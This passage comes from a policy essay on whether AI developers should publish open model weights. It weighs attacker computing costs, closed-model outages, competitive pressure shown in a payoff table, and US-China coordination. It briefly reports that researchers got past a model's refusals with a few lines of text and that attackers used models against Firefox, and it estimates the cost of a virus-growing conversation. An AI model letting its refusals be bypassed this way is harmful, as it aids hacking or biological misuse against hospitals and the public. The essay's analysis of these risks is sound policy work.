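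The other reply to the marginal-risk objection is that even a temporary delay is valuable. CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* puts China's leading models three to eight months behind America's and argues that the United States must use this time to give more people defensive tools. CFR is concerned with Chinese hackers, not open release, but its reasoning applies to both. If the flaws in a hospital's software aren't fixed during the delay, the delay only postpones the attack.

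Who gets access during that time also matters. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a select group of companies and agencies so they could repair their own systems and browsers. By July it was working with the US government to give more users access, including international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A hospital in Lagos or Chengdu is unlikely to be on such a list. It still benefits if the maker of its web browser is on the list, because browser updates go to everyone. But the list may not include anyone who maintains the hospital's locally written records system, and an open model might be the first capable tool its own staff can use. Withholding weights delays the threat to such hospitals, but it also delays their access to tools for defending themselves.

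### Can attackers afford the largest models?

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models need more computing power than most people have, and so does the Zhipu engineer whom Cheung and Wang interviewed. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, so the two statements are not fully independent. If they are right, most criminals could not use a huge model even if its weights were published, which would undermine a premise of the case for withholding them.

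Renting computers weakens this barrier considerably. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, so other hosts may charge more or less. The attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, which many criminal gangs could afford.

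A company that hosts the model may keep records and close an attacker's account. An attacker who wants more privacy can install the weights on rented machines, but this takes more money and skill. Retraining a model as large as Kimi K3 is harder still. But many attackers will not need to retrain anything, since FAR.AI got past Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals with a few lines of text.

Computing costs are also less of a barrier in biology than in hacking. They could stop someone from attacking thousands of networks at once, but they will not stop anyone from asking for advice. AISI estimated that a full-length attack with GLM-5.2 would cost $46, which pays for 100 million tokens. At the same rate, a long conversation about growing a virus might take 100,000 tokens and cost about five cents.

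Smaller models will probably lower the barrier further. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best AI within a year. These were new, more efficient models, not shrunken copies of older ones, so the pattern depends on developers continuing to publish small models. If it holds for dangerous abilities, those that require a rack of expensive processors at the end of 2026 will run on a good home computer by the end of 2027.

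The engineer's objection is therefore strongest in the first months after a release and for attacks that need enormous scale. A developer deciding whether to publish should assume that the cost of computing only delays attacks, because the weights stay public and that cost may fall.

### Closed models fail too, and suppliers can cut people off

In July 2026, Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of open weights, which 235 companies signed, including NVIDIA, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories wrote that relying solely on closed models is "not inherently safe" because people can breach and misuse those models too. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from restricting open models. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips used to run them.

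Testers have found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of some closed models, so the companies' argument has some merit. If closed safeguards failed as completely as open ones, keeping the weights private would prevent much less misuse. But the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness after discovering it, or withdraw the model if the fix fails. This advantage depends on the developer noticing the misuse and being willing to act. A careless company with a closed model could well do more harm than a careful one that releases the weights of a weaker model.

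The owner's power to withdraw a closed model also worries its customers. Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, two Chinese legal scholars whom Cheung and Wang cite, see three problems with relying on a foreign closed model: data leaves the country, the authorities cannot inspect the model, and the owner can stop the service. A Chinese closed model would solve the first two problems but not the third. Gu Lingyun of Peking University warned a court roundtable that nobody can recall published weights, but she also told it that open weights are "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". She evidently sees the danger and the benefit of open weights as connected.

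In June 2026, customers abroad lost access to Anthropic's two best models for almost three weeks because of a dispute between the company and the US government. A hospital running an open-weight model would not have been affected. AISI warns that release is irreversible, but it also counts it as a benefit that providers cannot change or discontinue a model people have downloaded. The developer's loss of control gives users security, so irreversibility alone is not enough to decide whether to publish weights.

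Open weights do not make users fully independent either. A ministry that downloads a model can keep it forever, but it still relies on the developer for the next one, and Beijing could block that release. Zhang expects developing countries that adopt Chinese open models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". He considers this a more persuasive way to spread China's rules than exporting them directly. A country might replace its dependence on an American service with dependence on Chinese technology, although it would have more freedom to modify what it has.

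This objection weighs another benefit against safety without denying that a model is dangerous. Its strength depends on what stays private. Critics judge the risks of a release by what it adds to the models already available, and the benefits can be judged the same way. If Moonshot withheld its next model, hospitals and ministries could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they would lose only the improvement. A developer could also give a government its own copy under contract. That would protect the government from a sudden cut-off, although each extra copy increases the chance of a leak.

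### When one developer holds back and another publishes

A company that withholds a dangerous model may achieve very little if a competitor publishes an equal one. Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. On December 3, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If no Chinese company had published its recent models but Amazon had still released Ergo, the best model attackers could download would have been 84 days further behind. That twelve-week delay could be useful if defenders took advantage of it, but Chinese restraint alone would not have produced a longer one.

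Holding back weights would also hurt the company that does it. Cheung and Wang quote an interview in which Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. Li said that publishing weights made a company famous and brought in business. Li added that it also made customers trust a Chinese company, since in the American market "people just don't accept your API". Companies with other income have more choice. ByteDance, for example, keeps its Doubao models closed.

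Promises to withhold weights may not be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two companies have equally dangerous models. If only one publishes its weights, it gains new business worth 4 and its rival loses customers worth 2. If both publish, each gains 1. If either publishes, each company also loses 3 from the resulting misuse. The table gives the result for one company.

| | Rival withholds | Rival publishes |
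|---|---|---|
| Company withholds | 0 | −5 |
| Company publishes | 1 | −2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by publishing. The rival faces the same choice, so both publish and each gets −2, although each would have got 0 if both had withheld. A fine of more than 3 for publishing would make withholding the better choice in either case.

The result depends on how much of the harm the companies bear themselves. If misuse reduced each company's payoff by 5 instead of 3, publishing alone would bring −1, and a company that trusted its rival to withhold would withhold too. The companies would then need a way to check on each other more than they would need a punishment. But most of the harm would fall on hospitals, banks and the public, so the first version, with a loss of 3, is probably more realistic. This is a good reason for the London signatories to want a binding legal agreement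 and to ask the United States and China to coordinate, since no single government can fine companies in both countries.

The two governments have different tools. Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 cover large language models, but developers who publish their models openly would get almost automatic licences. In January 2025, the United States issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted models whose weights were already public. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang write that nothing has replaced it, which leaves Washington with no legal means of controlling weights. By July 2026, people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models from particular countries. Such a ban could keep Chinese models out of American companies, but criminals would ignore it and American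 developers could still publish their own models.

People who disagree about open models can still agree on the need to coordinate. In Paris, Fu Ying recalled telling Henry Kissinger and former Google chief Eric Schmidt in 2019 that people would find a way to control AI if the United States and China worked together. She had warned them that machines were more likely to gain the upper hand if the two countries used advanced AI against each other. She blamed American efforts to block Chinese technology for damaging relations between the two countries, according to Tsinghua CISS.

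Countries could also begin coordinating without first agreeing to limit releases. A statement published by the Center for Data Innovation (2024) called for countries to study the safety of open-source AI together and to avoid restricting such research. Governments would find it easier to agree on shared tests than on shared delays, and the tests would give them a common basis for deciding later whether a delay was necessary.

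Progress has been limited. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two governments set up a dialogue in September 2026 after discussing AI during Xi's three-day visit to the White House. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. If two American companies could not quite agree on that, rival states will find it harder to agree on when to publish. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global limits that would prevent loss of control, but warned that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

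An agreement between those two countries would cover the developers of today's strongest open-weight models, but not a company elsewhere that caught up later. Catching up will get cheaper if small models keep improving as they have. Together, the two governments could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but they would have to bring in other countries or strengthen their defences before the delay ended.
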